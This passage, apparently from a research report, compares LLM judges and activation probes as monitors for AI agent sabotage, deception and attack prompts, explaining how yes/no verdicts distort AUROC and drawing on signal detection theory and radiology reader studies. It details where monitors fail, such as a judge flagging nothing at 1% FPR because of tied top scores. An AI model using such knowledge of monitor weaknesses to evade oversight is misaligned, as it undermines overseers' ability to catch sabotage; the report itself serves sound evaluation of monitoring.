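Either way, the entire fall from 0.905 to 0.269 could in principle happen with no change in judgement. A rating whose curve averages a TPR of 0.905 over FPRs from 0 to 0.2 can easily pass through the point with an FPR of 0.36 and a TPR of 0.97. If the yes/no cutoff fell at that point, the verdict would score 0.269. Whether it did depends on the judge's two error rates.

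The bell-curve judge and weaker probe from the previous section show the same thing with everything else held fixed.

| Monitor | AUROC | Normalised partial AUROC, FPR up to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, full evidence | 0.921 | 0.711 |
| Weaker probe | 0.856 | 0.542 |
| Judge, verdict at 1% FPR | 0.681 | 0.420 |
| Judge, verdict at 15.9% FPR | 0.841 | 0.508 |
| Judge, verdict at 30% FPR | 0.815 | 0.310 |

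The judge's yes/no verdict, at 30% FPR, loses about 0.11 of AUROC and 0.40 of partial AUROC. It catches 93% of bad cases, while the probe would catch only 84% at the same FPR. Yet the probe has the higher partial AUROC, 0.542 compared with 0.310 for the verdict.

As with ordinary AUROC, the low score is fair for a developer who can only use that verdict and can't tolerate many false alarms. It misleads only people who treat it as a measure of how well the judge can tell cases apart. Researchers who care about low false-alarm rates choose partial AUROC, so they are the most likely to underrate a judge whose default threshold is loose.

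### How published comparisons score the judge

Most published comparisons of judges and probes avoid the most direct form of the mistake, which is comparing a yes/no judge's AUROC with a probe's. None of the seven in the table below makes that comparison.

Three of the seven have not come up earlier in this report. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes that look for sabotage by AI agents with language models that read the agent's steps. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tries to detect false answers from Chinese models on politically censored topics. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares activation monitors with checking whether the model itself refused the request, which is even simpler than using a judge.

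| Comparison | What the judge (or its stand-in) outputs | Metric | Does it penalise a yes/no output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | A probability, from two prewritten continuations | AUROC; TPR at 1% FPR | No, the judge is graded |
| Gulati and Wunder | p(YES) | AUROC; errors caught within a review budget | No, the judge is graded |
| *Telling FIBS* | A score from 0 to 100 for each step | AUROC; TPR at 1% FPR | Partly, through ties at 100 |
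| Kramár and colleagues | Flag or don't flag | Weighted error at one threshold | No, but only the probe's threshold is tuned |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Yes or no | Balanced accuracy | No, the probe is cut to yes/no too |
| Radharapu and colleagues | A stated confidence, or the share of repeated verdicts that agree | Calibration error | No, order isn't scored |
| *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* | Refusal or no refusal | TPR at the refusal's own FPR | No |

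Having the judge give a graded score is the most direct fix, and in McKenzie and colleagues' tests the largest judges then outperformed the probes. At an FPR of 1%, the best language model caught 55% of high-stakes conversations and the best probe caught 43%. The ranking can still depend on the metric when every monitor gives graded scores. A smaller judge, a prompted Llama 3.1 8B, trailed the probes on AUROC but beat them at 1% FPR. This reversal happens because their ROC curves cross, and output resolution can't explain it because both kinds of monitor give continuous scores.

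### When 101 levels are not enough

A numeric score only helps if the judge uses many different values. The monitors in *Telling FIBS* could choose any whole number from 0 to 100, but some still behaved like yes/no judges at the strict end of the scale.

One monitor, based on the model Nemotron-3 Ultra, gave the top score of 100 to 1.03% of harmless steps. No threshold can separate steps that all score 100, and flagging them all would have meant an FPR of 1.03%, just over the limit of 1%. At that limit, the monitor therefore flagged nothing. A developer willing to act on a random 97% of the top-scored steps would have met the limit and still caught nearly all of the harmful steps that scored 100.

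The problem was worse for another monitor, based on Sol 6.1. Depending on the agent, 4.6% to 11.9% of harmless steps either scored 100 or led to a refusal or a provider block, both of which the scoring rule counted as maximum suspicion. This monitor also flagged nothing at 1% FPR, and random selection among its top-scored steps would have flagged only 8% to 22% of them.

One of the probes beat every monitor on every agent, on AUROC and at 1% FPR, when both were scored on the same steps. The ties at 100 can have lowered Sol 6.1's AUROC by at most 0.06, because they involve at most 11.9% of pairs and each tie loses at most half a point. There may be more ties at lower scores. A lead much larger than 0.06 would be hard to attribute to the ties at 100, but we can learn almost nothing about the judge from a score of zero at 1% FPR except how often it gives the maximum score.

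The judge in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, whose scale describes four bands of suspicion, could have a milder form of the same weakness. If it tends to use one number per band, its scores have only four levels in practice.

### Cutting the probe down to yes or no

Kramár et al. and Casademunt et al. instead turned the probe's score into a verdict, so the result depends on where each monitor's threshold happens to fall.

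*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes two judges compared at their defaults as "two arbitrary points on two different curves". In Kramár and colleagues' results, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% of short attack prompts and flagged 6.7% of the harmless questions that resemble them, while Flash missed 8.6% and flagged 14.1%. Their balanced accuracies are 0.886 and 0.887. Flash flags more prompts of both kinds, but on this evidence neither model is better at distinguishing attacks from harmless questions.

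In the same study, the probes had an advantage that the judges lacked. Kramár and colleagues picked each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error on validation data, then reported that same weighted error on the test data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The judges had no threshold to adjust, so their balance between the two errors came with the prompt. (Eight other prompts brought no significant improvement.)

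Flash still had the lowest error, at 2.04%, followed by Pro at 2.21% and the best probe trained only on short prompts at 2.50%. Kramár and colleagues write that this probe outperforms all the language models, but two of the three have lower error in their results table. So this comparison probably favors the probes a little, and the best judges still do slightly better.

Casademunt and colleagues' setup may favour the judge. They trained their probes much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did in earlier work on deception, and set the threshold so that a probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. They compared the probe's balanced accuracy with that of the judge, which was the censored model itself, prompted to classify its own answers. The probe did worse than the judge on Qwen3-32B and about as well on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

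A threshold that strict is poorly suited to balanced accuracy. Cooney and colleagues' lie-detection probe, with a threshold set in the same way, looked nearly useless on that metric even though it ranked cases fairly well. Some of the Qwen3-32B probe's deficit could therefore come from its threshold. A single badly placed threshold may be hiding the probe's ability to rank cases, much as it does for the judge in an AUROC comparison.

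### Leaving the ranking out

Radharapu and colleagues compared probes and judges on calibration, which does not reward a monitor for ranking examples finely. A judge that gave every verdict the same confidence would have no calibration error if that confidence matched its accuracy. The probes' advantage in this study therefore did not come from having finer scores. With Llama 70B judging factual and reasoning tasks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.025 for the probe, 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence, and 0.202 when confidence came from a majority vote over ten answers.

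Gao describes two more studies in which the problem hardly arises. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* compares monitors that read an agent's reasoning with monitors that see only its actions, so no probe could benefit. *PrefixGuard* includes LLM judges among its baselines but reports results at calibrated false-alarm rates.

The study of refusals uses the same idea, and AUROC could easily have reversed its result. The researchers reworded harmful requests to look harmless and harmless requests to look harmful. The typical model then refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. At the same FPR, an activation monitor called Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests. It did worse than the model's own refusals in 13 models and better in none.

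Refusal, treated as a yes/no signal with those error rates, has an AUROC of 0.638. A monitor with bell-curve scores that catches 23% of bad cases at an FPR of 4.5% has an AUROC of about 0.75. If the published comparison had used AUROC, the activation monitor would have clearly won, even though it misses more harmful requests than refusal does at the only FPR where the two can be compared directly.

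## What can signal detection theory recover from a single yes/no result?

The bell-curve estimate of 0.75 for Latent Guard's AUROC needed only its catch rate and false-alarm rate. The same calculation gives 0.81 for the refusals that beat it, which ranks them ahead again. So we can estimate the AUROC of the evidence behind a yes/no signal and compare it with a probe's. The method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people perceive faint signals. It relies on an assumption about the evidence that we can't test with a single pair of rates, and the estimate for a strict judge depends heavily on that assumption.

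### Evidence and a criterion

In signal detection theory, every case produces some amount of evidence on a hidden scale, and the judge says yes when that amount exceeds a fixed level, called the criterion. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives everyday examples of such evidence, such as how familiar a word seems in a memory test or how guilty a defendant looks to a juror. Bad cases produce more evidence than good ones on average, but the amount varies within each group, so the two distributions overlap.

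The judge's TPR and FPR then depend on its criterion and its sensitivity, which d-prime measures as the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Lowering the criterion raises both rates, while a higher d-prime lets the judge catch more bad cases without raising more false alarms.

If both distributions are normal and have the same spread, the two rates give both quantities:

d-prime = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

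c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

Here z is the inverse of Φ, so z(0.841) is 1 and z(0.159) is −1. The number c is the distance from the criterion to the midpoint between the two means. It is positive for a judge that is reluctant to say yes and negative for one that says yes readily. The AUROC of the evidence depends only on d-prime:

AUROC = Φ(d-prime/√2)

In the earlier example, the judge's evidence for bad cases averages 2 standard deviations above its evidence for harmless ones. With the criterion at the midpoint, d-prime is 1 − (−1) = 2. With the criterion at 1% FPR, where the judge catches 37.2% of bad cases, d-prime is −0.326 − (−2.326) = 2. Both values give an AUROC of 0.921, the same as for the judge's full evidence, although the verdicts' own AUROCs were 0.841 and 0.681.

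Those two figures differ because a verdict's AUROC mixes sensitivity with the criterion:

AUROC of the verdict = ½ + ½ × [Φ(d-prime/2 − c) − Φ(−d-prime/2 − c)]

With d-prime fixed at 2, the verdict AUROC is 0.841 when c is 0 and 0.681 when c is 1.33. Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example also has a d-prime of 2, but its criterion favours yes (c = −0.5), so its verdict AUROC would be 0.812. A much poorer judge, with a d-prime of 0.94 and a neutral criterion, could also have a verdict AUROC of 0.681.

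On short attack prompts and the harmless questions that resemble them, the two Gemini judges that Kramár and colleagues tested have nearly the same sensitivity but different criteria. Flash has a d-prime of 2.44 and a c of −0.15, and Pro has a d-prime of 2.49 and a c of 0.25. The formula gives both an AUROC of about 0.96, while the AUROC calculated directly from their yes/no verdicts is 0.89.

### When the spreads differ

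Stanislaw and Todorov warn that yes/no data can't test the assumption of equal spreads, which they consider particularly suspect. Suppose the evidence for bad cases has a standard deviation σ times as large as the evidence for harmless ones. *Binormal model*, a textbook chapter on ROC analysis, derives the curve for this case. Measured in standard deviations of the harmless cases, the distance between the means is

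μ = σ × z(TPR) − z(FPR)

and the area is

AUROC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²))

For the strict verdict with σ at 1.5, μ is 1.5 × (−0.326) + 2.326 = 1.837. Dividing by √3.25 gives 1.019, so the AUROC is 0.846. This curve fits the verdict exactly as well as the curve with an AUROC of 0.921 does.

| Spread of bad cases relative to harmless ones | AUROC estimated from the midpoint verdict | AUROC estimated from the verdict at 1% FPR |
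|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.920 | 0.947 |
| 1 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 1.5 | 0.917 | 0.846 |
| 2 | 0.910 | 0.773 |

Changing the assumed ratio of spreads barely affects the AUROC estimated from the midpoint verdict. It changes the estimate from the strict verdict enough to reverse the judge's ranking against the weaker probe, which has an AUROC of 0.856. The judge is ahead by 0.065 assuming equal spreads, but behind by 0.010 assuming a ratio of 1.5. The correction matters most for strict verdicts, which are the kind developers want because they produce few false alarms.

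Unequal spreads seem to be common. According to *Binormal model*, most ROC datasets are consistent with a σ above 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found the same in three small open language models answering factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The evidence varied roughly 1.2 to 1.9 times as much for correct answers as for wrong ones. The study didn't involve judging transcripts, so this ratio may not carry over. But bad transcripts probably vary more than harmless ones when some contain blatant sabotage and others a single misleading sentence.

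Estimates from strict verdicts also depend on very few false alarms. An FPR of 1% on 200 harmless cases is only two false alarms. The equal-spread estimate would be 0.944 with one false alarm and 0.889 with four.

A second operating point would settle the spread. If the developer loosened the strict judge until its FPR reached 15.9%, equal spreads predict that it would catch 84% of bad cases, and a ratio of 1.5 predicts 71%. More generally,

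1/σ = [z(TPR₂) − z(TPR₁)] / [z(FPR₂) − z(FPR₁)]

where the subscripts mark the two operating points. This is the slope of the ROC curve after z has converted both axes, and Cacioli's ratios come from slopes of this kind. Two points determine μ and σ exactly, so they leave nothing over to check whether the bell-curve shape was right in the first place. That takes a third, and graded ratings supply several at once.

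### What one point guarantees without bell curves

Instead of assuming bell curves, we can assume only that the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right. The observed point then sets a lower and an upper bound on the area under the curve.

The lower limit is the verdict's own AUROC, because keeping only the verdict can't raise the area under a curve without sags.

For the upper limit, draw a straight line that touches the curve at the observed point. A concave curve lies on or below this line everywhere, so the most it can do is follow the line up to the top edge of the plot and then run flat. If the line's slope is m, the part of the plot above it is a triangle in the upper left corner. Its height is 1 − TPR + m × FPR and its width is FPR + (1 − TPR)/m. Half their product is smallest when m equals (1 − TPR)/FPR, which makes the triangle's area 2 × FPR × (1 −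 TPR). So

AUROC ≤ 1 − 2 × FPR × (1 − TPR)

This limit holds when the TPR is at least one half and the FPR is at most one half. If both rates are below one half, the best available line passes through the lower left corner, and the limit becomes 1 − FPR/(2 × TPR).

The limits are 0.841 and 0.950 for the midpoint verdict, and 0.681 and 0.987 for the verdict at 1% FPR. The second range includes both mediocre and excellent monitors.

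A judge could fall at the bottom of that range. Suppose it recognises blatant misbehaviour with certainty, which makes up 37% of the bad cases, but can't tell the rest from harmless transcripts. At 1% FPR it would catch about 37% of bad cases, like the strict judge, but its full scores would have an AUROC of only 0.68, no better than its yes/no verdicts alone would give.

The usual reason for expecting concavity is an argument by Donald Norman, which Macmillan and Creelman (1996) repeat in *Triangles in ROC space*. A curve that sagged below the straight lines from the observed point to the corners would do worse than random mixing. Real scores can still produce such a curve, as with the judge that scored security drills as more suspicious than attacks. If the curve is allowed to sag, the midpoint verdict is consistent with any area under the curve from 0.708 to 0.975.

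### A-prime and its correction

Researchers who wanted one number instead of a range have often used A-prime, which Pollack and Norman (1964) introduced in *A non-parametric analysis of recognition experiments*:

A-prime = ½ + (TPR − FPR) × (1 + TPR − FPR) / [4 × TPR × (1 − FPR)]

It is the average of a lower and an upper area. The lower area is again the area under the two lines from the observed point to the corners. For the upper area, Pollack and Norman extended each line past the observed point to the edge of the plot and took everything beneath the extensions. At the midpoint verdict, the upper area is 0.970, higher than the 0.950 above. A concave curve can follow either extension but not both, because following both would require it to get steeper at the observed point.

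Zhang and Mueller (2005), in *A Note on ROC Analysis and Non-Parametric Estimate of Sensitivity*, corrected an earlier attempt to repair this. Their index, A, has separate formulas for different regions of the ROC plot, which the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/sigdetinR* gives as computer code. Where the TPR is at least one half and the FPR at most one half, the formula is

A = ¾ + (TPR − FPR)/4 − FPR × (1 − TPR)

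This is exactly halfway between the two limits for a concave curve.

A-prime became popular because people believed it made no assumptions about the evidence. Macmillan and Creelman found 403 articles from 1970 to 1994 that cited the papers behind A-prime and a related measure of response bias. In a sample of 40 of these articles, 28 applied the measures to data, and 25 of those gave freedom from assumptions as the reason.

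Macmillan and Creelman show that the belief is wrong. Any index of sensitivity implies a family of ROC curves, because it treats all pairs of rates that give the same value as equally sensitive. When A-prime is low, its curves nearly match those produced by logistic distributions, which look like normal distributions with heavier tails. When A-prime is high, its curves match those produced by rectangular distributions, in which every level of evidence within a range is equally likely. Macmillan and Creelman report that ROC data often support the logistic shape but don't support the rectangular one.

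The logistic shape leads to a formula of its own. Write R for the odds ratio, [TPR/(1 − TPR)] / [FPR/(1 − FPR)]. If both distributions are logistic with equal spreads, the distance between them is ln R, and integrating the curve gives

AUROC = R × (R − 1 − ln R) / (R − 1)²

Here are all these methods applied to the same judge, whose evidence really has an AUROC of 0.921.

| Method | Midpoint verdict | Verdict at 1% FPR |
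|---|---|---|
| Limits for a concave curve | 0.841 to 0.950 | 0.681 to 0.987 |
| A-prime | 0.906 | 0.835 |
| Zhang and Mueller's A | 0.896 | 0.834 |
| Logistic, equal spreads | 0.909 | 0.946 |
| Normal, equal spreads | 0.921 | 0.921 |

The normal formula does best here only because the example's evidence is normally distributed. The other three estimates change when the same judge becomes stricter, so none of them separates sensitivity from the criterion in this example. Zhang and Mueller's A has the clearest meaning, but using the midpoint of the allowed range is still a choice, and at 1% FPR the true area could be as much as 0.15 higher or lower.

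Medical statisticians have the same problem when a laboratory test produces a number but the published study reports only positive or negative. *ROC curves and the areas under them for dichotomized tests* (1994) gives equations for estimating the ROC curve and its area from one pair of rates when the test results follow a logistic or normal distribution. It also shows that the curve can become skewed when doctors don't verify the disease equally in all patients.

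That warning applies directly to monitors. Suppose reviewers check every transcript the midpoint judge flags but only a tenth of the others, and calculate the rates from what they checked. They would measure a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 65%. The normal formula would turn these into an AUROC of 0.884 instead of 0.921. (The logistic estimate would stay at 0.909, because this kind of selection leaves the odds ratio unchanged.)

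### Does an LLM judge fit the model?

The normal model can apply even though a language model's p(YES) tends to bunch up near 0 and 1 and looks nothing like a bell curve. Only the order of the cases matters, so we can stretch the scale freely, as if the distributions were drawn on Macmillan and Creelman's imagined rubber sheet. The normal model requires only that some stretching of the scale would make both distributions normal at once.

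Randomness in the verdict is harder to separate out, because sampling a one-word answer has the same effect as adding noise to the evidence, and d-prime then describes the noisy evidence. Suppose a judge's log-odds of saying yes to a case are x, and the developer samples the answer at temperature T. The chance of a yes is 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)), which is exactly the chance that x plus noise from a logistic distribution of scale T is above zero. If the log-odds for the two kinds of case each have a standard deviation of 2, and their means are 4 apart, ranking by p(YES) gives an AUROC of 0.921. Verdicts sampled at a temperature of 1 would lead to an estimate of roughly 0.85.

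This matters more for some models than for others. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one model changed its decision across three identical runs in 16.8% of conditions, while two Claude Opus models did so in about 1%.

Temperature is therefore also a poor substitute for a criterion. For a one-word answer, raising it only adds noise, without changing the level of evidence at which yes and no are equally likely. Cacioli found that temperature didn't act as a criterion when models answered questions either. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 2.0, c rose as predicted, but AUROC also rose, by 0.071 to 0.146, even as the models got fewer questions right. The temperature had changed the answers themselves. A judge that writes out its reasoning before a verdict could have a similar problem, since sampling changes the reasoning too.

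Chen and colleagues' main experiment is the most direct application of signal detection theory to LLM judges. In 19 tasks, five models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. The models could always see the review that exposed the error. Chen and colleagues varied how much the recommending assistant wrote about the checks it claimed to have made.

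With no such account, the judges rejected 99% of the bad recommendations and 39% of the good ones. With a detailed account, they rejected all the bad ones and 60% of the good ones. The AUROC of these verdicts would be 0.80 without the account and 0.70 with it, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would score below the judges in the first case and above them in the second. Across the conditions, d-prime stayed between 2.25 and 2.68, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the judges had become more suspicious but no worse at telling good from bad.

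I think the conclusion about sensitivity is stronger than the data allow. When a judge catches every bad case, z(TPR) is infinite. The standard remedy, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total number of bad cases and the total number of good cases. The resulting d-prime depends on how many cases were judged. With about 285 judgements of bad recommendations, all correct, d-prime in the detailed condition is about 2.7. With ten times as many, all correct, it would be 3.3. If the true catch rate were 99%, which 285 correct judgements can't rule out, d-prime would be 2.1.

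The results for single models show how unreliable the d-prime estimate is when the hit rate is at its ceiling. Chen and colleagues write that d-prime "does not collapse", but their published figures for Qwen3-next-80b imply that it fell from about 2.2 to 0.7 as false alarms rose from 58% to 96%. The same figures imply that the model caught every planted error both times, so the fall isn't good evidence of lost sensitivity either. Errors that the judges sometimes miss would be a much better test.

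Pooling the five models adds a further distortion because they had different criteria. For example, if we average the rates of the midpoint and strict verdicts above, the formula gives a d-prime of 1.65, even though both sets of verdicts come from one judge with a d-prime of 2. The same distortion occurs when a test set mixes kinds of task and the judge's criterion differs between them.

A change of prompt can change the judge's sensitivity as well as its criterion. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with the restaurant it described, Qwen's false alarms under the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65%. They treat this as a shift in the criterion. By the formula, though, d-prime rose from 0.7 to 2.0. A rise in sensitivity would make sense, since the judge could now see whose prices a customer was complaining about. Telling a judge to be more lenient to get a second operating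 point may likewise change what it looks for, in which case the two points belong to different curves.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models choose to act, also estimates d-prime and the criterion, but in a different way. It gives each question an evidence score and tracks how often the model says yes as that score rises. The steepness of the rise corresponds to d-prime, and the score at which the model switches from no to yes corresponds to the criterion. A monitor's developer could do this using only yes/no verdicts, but would need test transcripts that somebody had already graded by how bad they were.

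## What did medical reader studies learn about rating scales?

Researchers in radiology had to compare verdicts with scores decades before anyone built an AI monitor. A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram gives a yes or no on whether to recall the woman for more tests, while software that reads the same mammogram gives a number. Even two radiologists are hard to compare by their verdicts, since one may recall patients more readily than the other. According to *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists’ performance by visual search task*, Lusted introduced ROC analysis to radiology in 1971, and researchers comparing radiologists have used it almost exclusively since. To get a curve rather than a single point, they asked radiologists how confident they were instead of asking for a yes or no.

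### Four operating points from one session

In the rating method, a reader grades every case, often from 1 (definitely no disease) to 5 (definitely disease). The researcher then converts the grades to yes/no verdicts at each of the four cutoffs between grades, and each cutoff gives an FPR and a TPR. The table shows the results for the judge from the earlier examples, whose evidence averages 0 for harmless cases and 2 for bad ones. The judge's grade rises by one at evidence levels of 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2.

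| Grades that count as a yes | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 2% | 50% |
| 4 and 5 | 9% | 75% |
| 3 to 5 | 25% | 91% |
| 2 to 5 | 50% | 98% |

Some psychologists ask for a yes or no first and then for a confidence level. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* explains that three confidence levels give five operating points. The middle point is the plain yes/no result. The verdict has to lie on the rating curve because both come from the same answer.

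Each extra level breaks up some ties, so the area under the straight lines climbs back towards the area for the full evidence.

| Levels | Where the cuts are | AUROC | Standard error with 100 bad and 100 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.888 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2 | 0.910 | 0.020 |
| 11 | every third of a unit from −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.919 | 0.019 |
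| No limit | none | 0.921 | 0.018 |

Adding a third level recovers more than half of the AUROC lost by using a yes/no verdict, and five levels recover 85%. With three levels, this judge would again have a higher AUROC than the weaker probe from the earlier example, which scored 0.856.

The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measured AUROC, also shrinks as the rating scale gains levels. Researchers testing two monitors on separate cases would need about 45% more cases to detect a small difference in d-prime with yes/no verdicts than with full scores, but only about 8% more with five well-placed grades.

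These figures depend on where the cuts are. *Binormal model* describes a reader with the same evidence who gives an exact score to every case above 1.5 and the same low rating to all the rest. That reader has unlimited rating levels but an AUROC of only 0.824, which is lower than that of a yes/no verdict cut at the midpoint. A yes/no verdict cut at 1.5 would get 0.812, so the exact scores add only 0.012.

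### Fitting a smooth curve

Straight lines between rating points run below the smooth curve that the reader's evidence would trace. In 1969 Dorfman and Alf published a way to estimate that curve from the grades. They assumed that both kinds of case have normally distributed evidence and that the reader cuts the scale at fixed places. If the bad cases have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and grade r covers the evidence between cuts k₁ and k₂, then

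share of harmless cases with grade r = Φ(k₂) − Φ(k₁)

share of bad cases with grade r = Φ((k₂ − μ)/σ) − Φ((k₁ − μ)/σ)

A computer searches for the μ, σ and cuts that make the observed counts most probable. Five grades give eight independent shares, four for each kind of case. There are six unknowns (μ, σ and four cuts), which leaves two degrees of freedom to test whether the bell-curve shape fits. With enough cases, the fitted curve for the judge in the tables would have an area of 0.921, which recovers the area lost by joining the points with straight lines.

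Charles Metz extended this method to laboratory tests with continuous results. His program, LABROC, puts the results in order, groups them into categories and treats the categories as grades. *A Comparison of Parametric and Nonparametric Approaches to ROC Analysis* (Hajian-Tilaki, Hanley and colleagues, 1997) compared LABROC with counting pairs on the raw scores, using 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients, bell curves of equal width and a true area of 0.90, the two methods were off by 0.002 and 0.001 on average, with standard errors of 0.020 and 0.021. Fitting a curve to twenty categories therefore did as well as using the raw scores. The largest average error in any setting was 0.023, for a fitted curve where the diseased patients' results were strongly skewed.

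LABROC set its categories so that the operating points were spread along the curve, an advantage that human graders lack. Hajian-Tilaki and colleagues warn that counting pairs tends to underestimate the area under the curve for rating data, particularly when the operating points are bunched together.

### The same radiologists, asked both ways

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) tested whether readers judge differently when asked for a grade instead of a decision. In *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study*, nine experienced radiologists rated 155 screening mammograms using both the usual choice to recall the woman or not and a score from 0 to 100. For each radiologist, the researchers drew the ROC curve from the scores, plotted the recall decisions as a point, and measured the vertical distance between them, which is the difference in TPR at the same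 FPR.

Four radiologists did better with the scores, four did better with the yes/no decision, and one had a yes/no point exactly on the curve. The average distance from the curve was 0.016, with a 95% interval from −0.021 to 0.063. So these radiologists seem to have used the same evidence in both formats. The result is much less certain for any one radiologist, because the individual intervals averaged about 0.2 wide.

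Another experiment shows how the output format affects a comparison. Eight radiologists read 77 breast examinations using mammography alone and then mammography plus tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of breast X-ray, and gave both kinds of answer.

| Radiologists' answers | AUROC, mammography alone | AUROC, with tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Recall or don't recall | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

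Tomosynthesis helped in both formats. But a researcher who had scores for mammography alone and only recall decisions for the combination would have compared 0.89 with 0.90 and concluded that tomosynthesis barely helped. With the formats swapped, the gain would have looked like 0.17. Comparing a probe's scores with a judge's yes/no verdicts mixes formats in the same way.

Reducing the radiologists' ratings to yes/no verdicts lowered their AUROC by 0.10 and 0.06. If the ratings for positive and negative cases followed bell curves of equal width, the best possible cutoffs would have lowered it by 0.08 and 0.07, so these readers had chosen sensible cutoffs. The same reduction lowered AUROC by 0.15 to 0.29 for Gulati and Wunder's models, which accepted nearly all of their own maths answers.

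The yes/no answers gave stronger statistical evidence for tomosynthesis than the scores did. The average gain in AUROC was 0.12 with verdicts (5.0 standard errors from zero) and 0.07 with scores (2.7 standard errors). This is probably because tomosynthesis also moved the readers' cuts. On average, they recalled 25% of the negative examinations without it and 10% with it. A better-placed cut raises the AUROC of the verdicts but doesn't affect the AUROC of the scores. For one reader, whose FPR fell from 50% to 9%, the yes/no AUROC rose by 0.16 and the scored AUROC by only 0.02.

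In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), radiologists' scores gave stronger evidence than their yes/no verdicts that AI software helped them. Six radiologists read 258 ultrasound examinations, half of them malignant, first without the software and then with it. They decided whether to recall each patient and gave a score from −100 to +100. The AUROC of the scores rose from 0.921 to 0.953 (p = 0.002). The published error rates imply that the AUROC of the verdicts rose by more, from 0.79 to 0.84, but that change could have been due to chance (p = 0.061). The radiologists saw the software's estimated likelihood of cancer before they settled on their own, so part of the rise in the scores' AUROC could come from them moving towards the software's estimate.

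### What went wrong in CT colonography

The best-documented case against confidence scores comes from a study of CT colonography, a scan of the bowel for polyps that can turn into cancer. Ten radiologists read scans of 107 patients, 60 of whom had polyps, with and without software that marks suspicious spots. The study was meant to support a US licence for the software, and the US regulator strongly preferred AUROC. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) describes what happened when the researchers tried to calculate AUROC.

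The radiologists were supposed to score each possible polyp from 1 to 100, using 1 to 24 for anything that was probably not a polyp. But they scored only what they believed were polyps, usually with high confidence, and gave no score to the harmless folds and lumps in a normal bowel. The statisticians had to enter a zero for every patient without a score. Zero became every radiologist's most common score, and only 15% to 47% of the patients, depending on the radiologist, affected the shape of the ROC curve.

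The radiologists also raised very few false alarms, with a median of two patients per reader when they worked without the software. All the observed operating points were therefore at the left edge of the plot, and the rest of the curve was extrapolated. Mallett and colleagues estimated the area in three ways for five readers they picked to illustrate the problems. The "proper" fit in the table is a bell-curve method that doesn't allow the curve to sag.

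| Reader, without the software | Counting pairs | Standard bell-curve fit | "Proper" fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.922 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| 4 | not calculated | failed | 1 |
| 5 | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.641 |

For reader 2, the choice of method changes the AUROC by up to 0.215. Published comparisons of two imaging tests typically find a difference of about 0.07.

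The methods disagree because they treat the zeros differently. Counting pairs gives half credit for each tie, as if the reader had no way to rank those patients. The fits assume the reader could have ranked them about as well as bell curves predict. A radiologist who saw nothing suspicious in either of two scans probably had little to rank them by. The lower figures therefore seem closer to the truth for this task.

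The area under a fitted curve can also rise when a reader's scores get worse. Reader 4, when using the software, raised two false alarms, with scores of 40 and 50, and had a fitted area of 0.84. When Mallett and colleagues changed both scores to 70, making the reader more confident in two mistakes, the fitted area rose to 0.96. Under pair counting, that change could only lower the area or leave it the same.

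With the software, reader 3 caught 22 percentage points more of the patients with polyps and wrongly flagged 11 points more of those without, but the AUROC calculated from reader 3's scores fell. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the yes/no reports, rose by 2 to 6.5 points for all five readers, while the AUROC from their scores rose for only two. Mallett and colleagues chose these five readers as illustrations, so their results can't show how often the two measures conflict.

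It is also unclear what the scores mean. Mallett and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists gave ten different explanations for "high confidence", including that the image was good and that the finding looked familiar. In the colonography study, larger polyps tended to get higher scores. Gur reviewed several of his own studies of clearly defined abnormalities, and in all but a few of them, over 90% of the scores were above 89 or below 11.

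Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, add that AUROC takes no account of what each kind of mistake costs. In one survey on bowel cancer screening, patients and clinicians would accept 2,250 false alarms to find one more cancer. They propose a measure based on verdicts, called net benefit:

net benefit = change in TPR + change in TNR × (1/W) × (1 − p)/p

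Here p is the share of people with the disease, and W is the number of extra false alarms that one extra detection is worth. In a second colonography study, with 16 radiologists and W set to 3, the software had a net benefit of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.1 to 9.3).

### How defenders of ROC ratings reply

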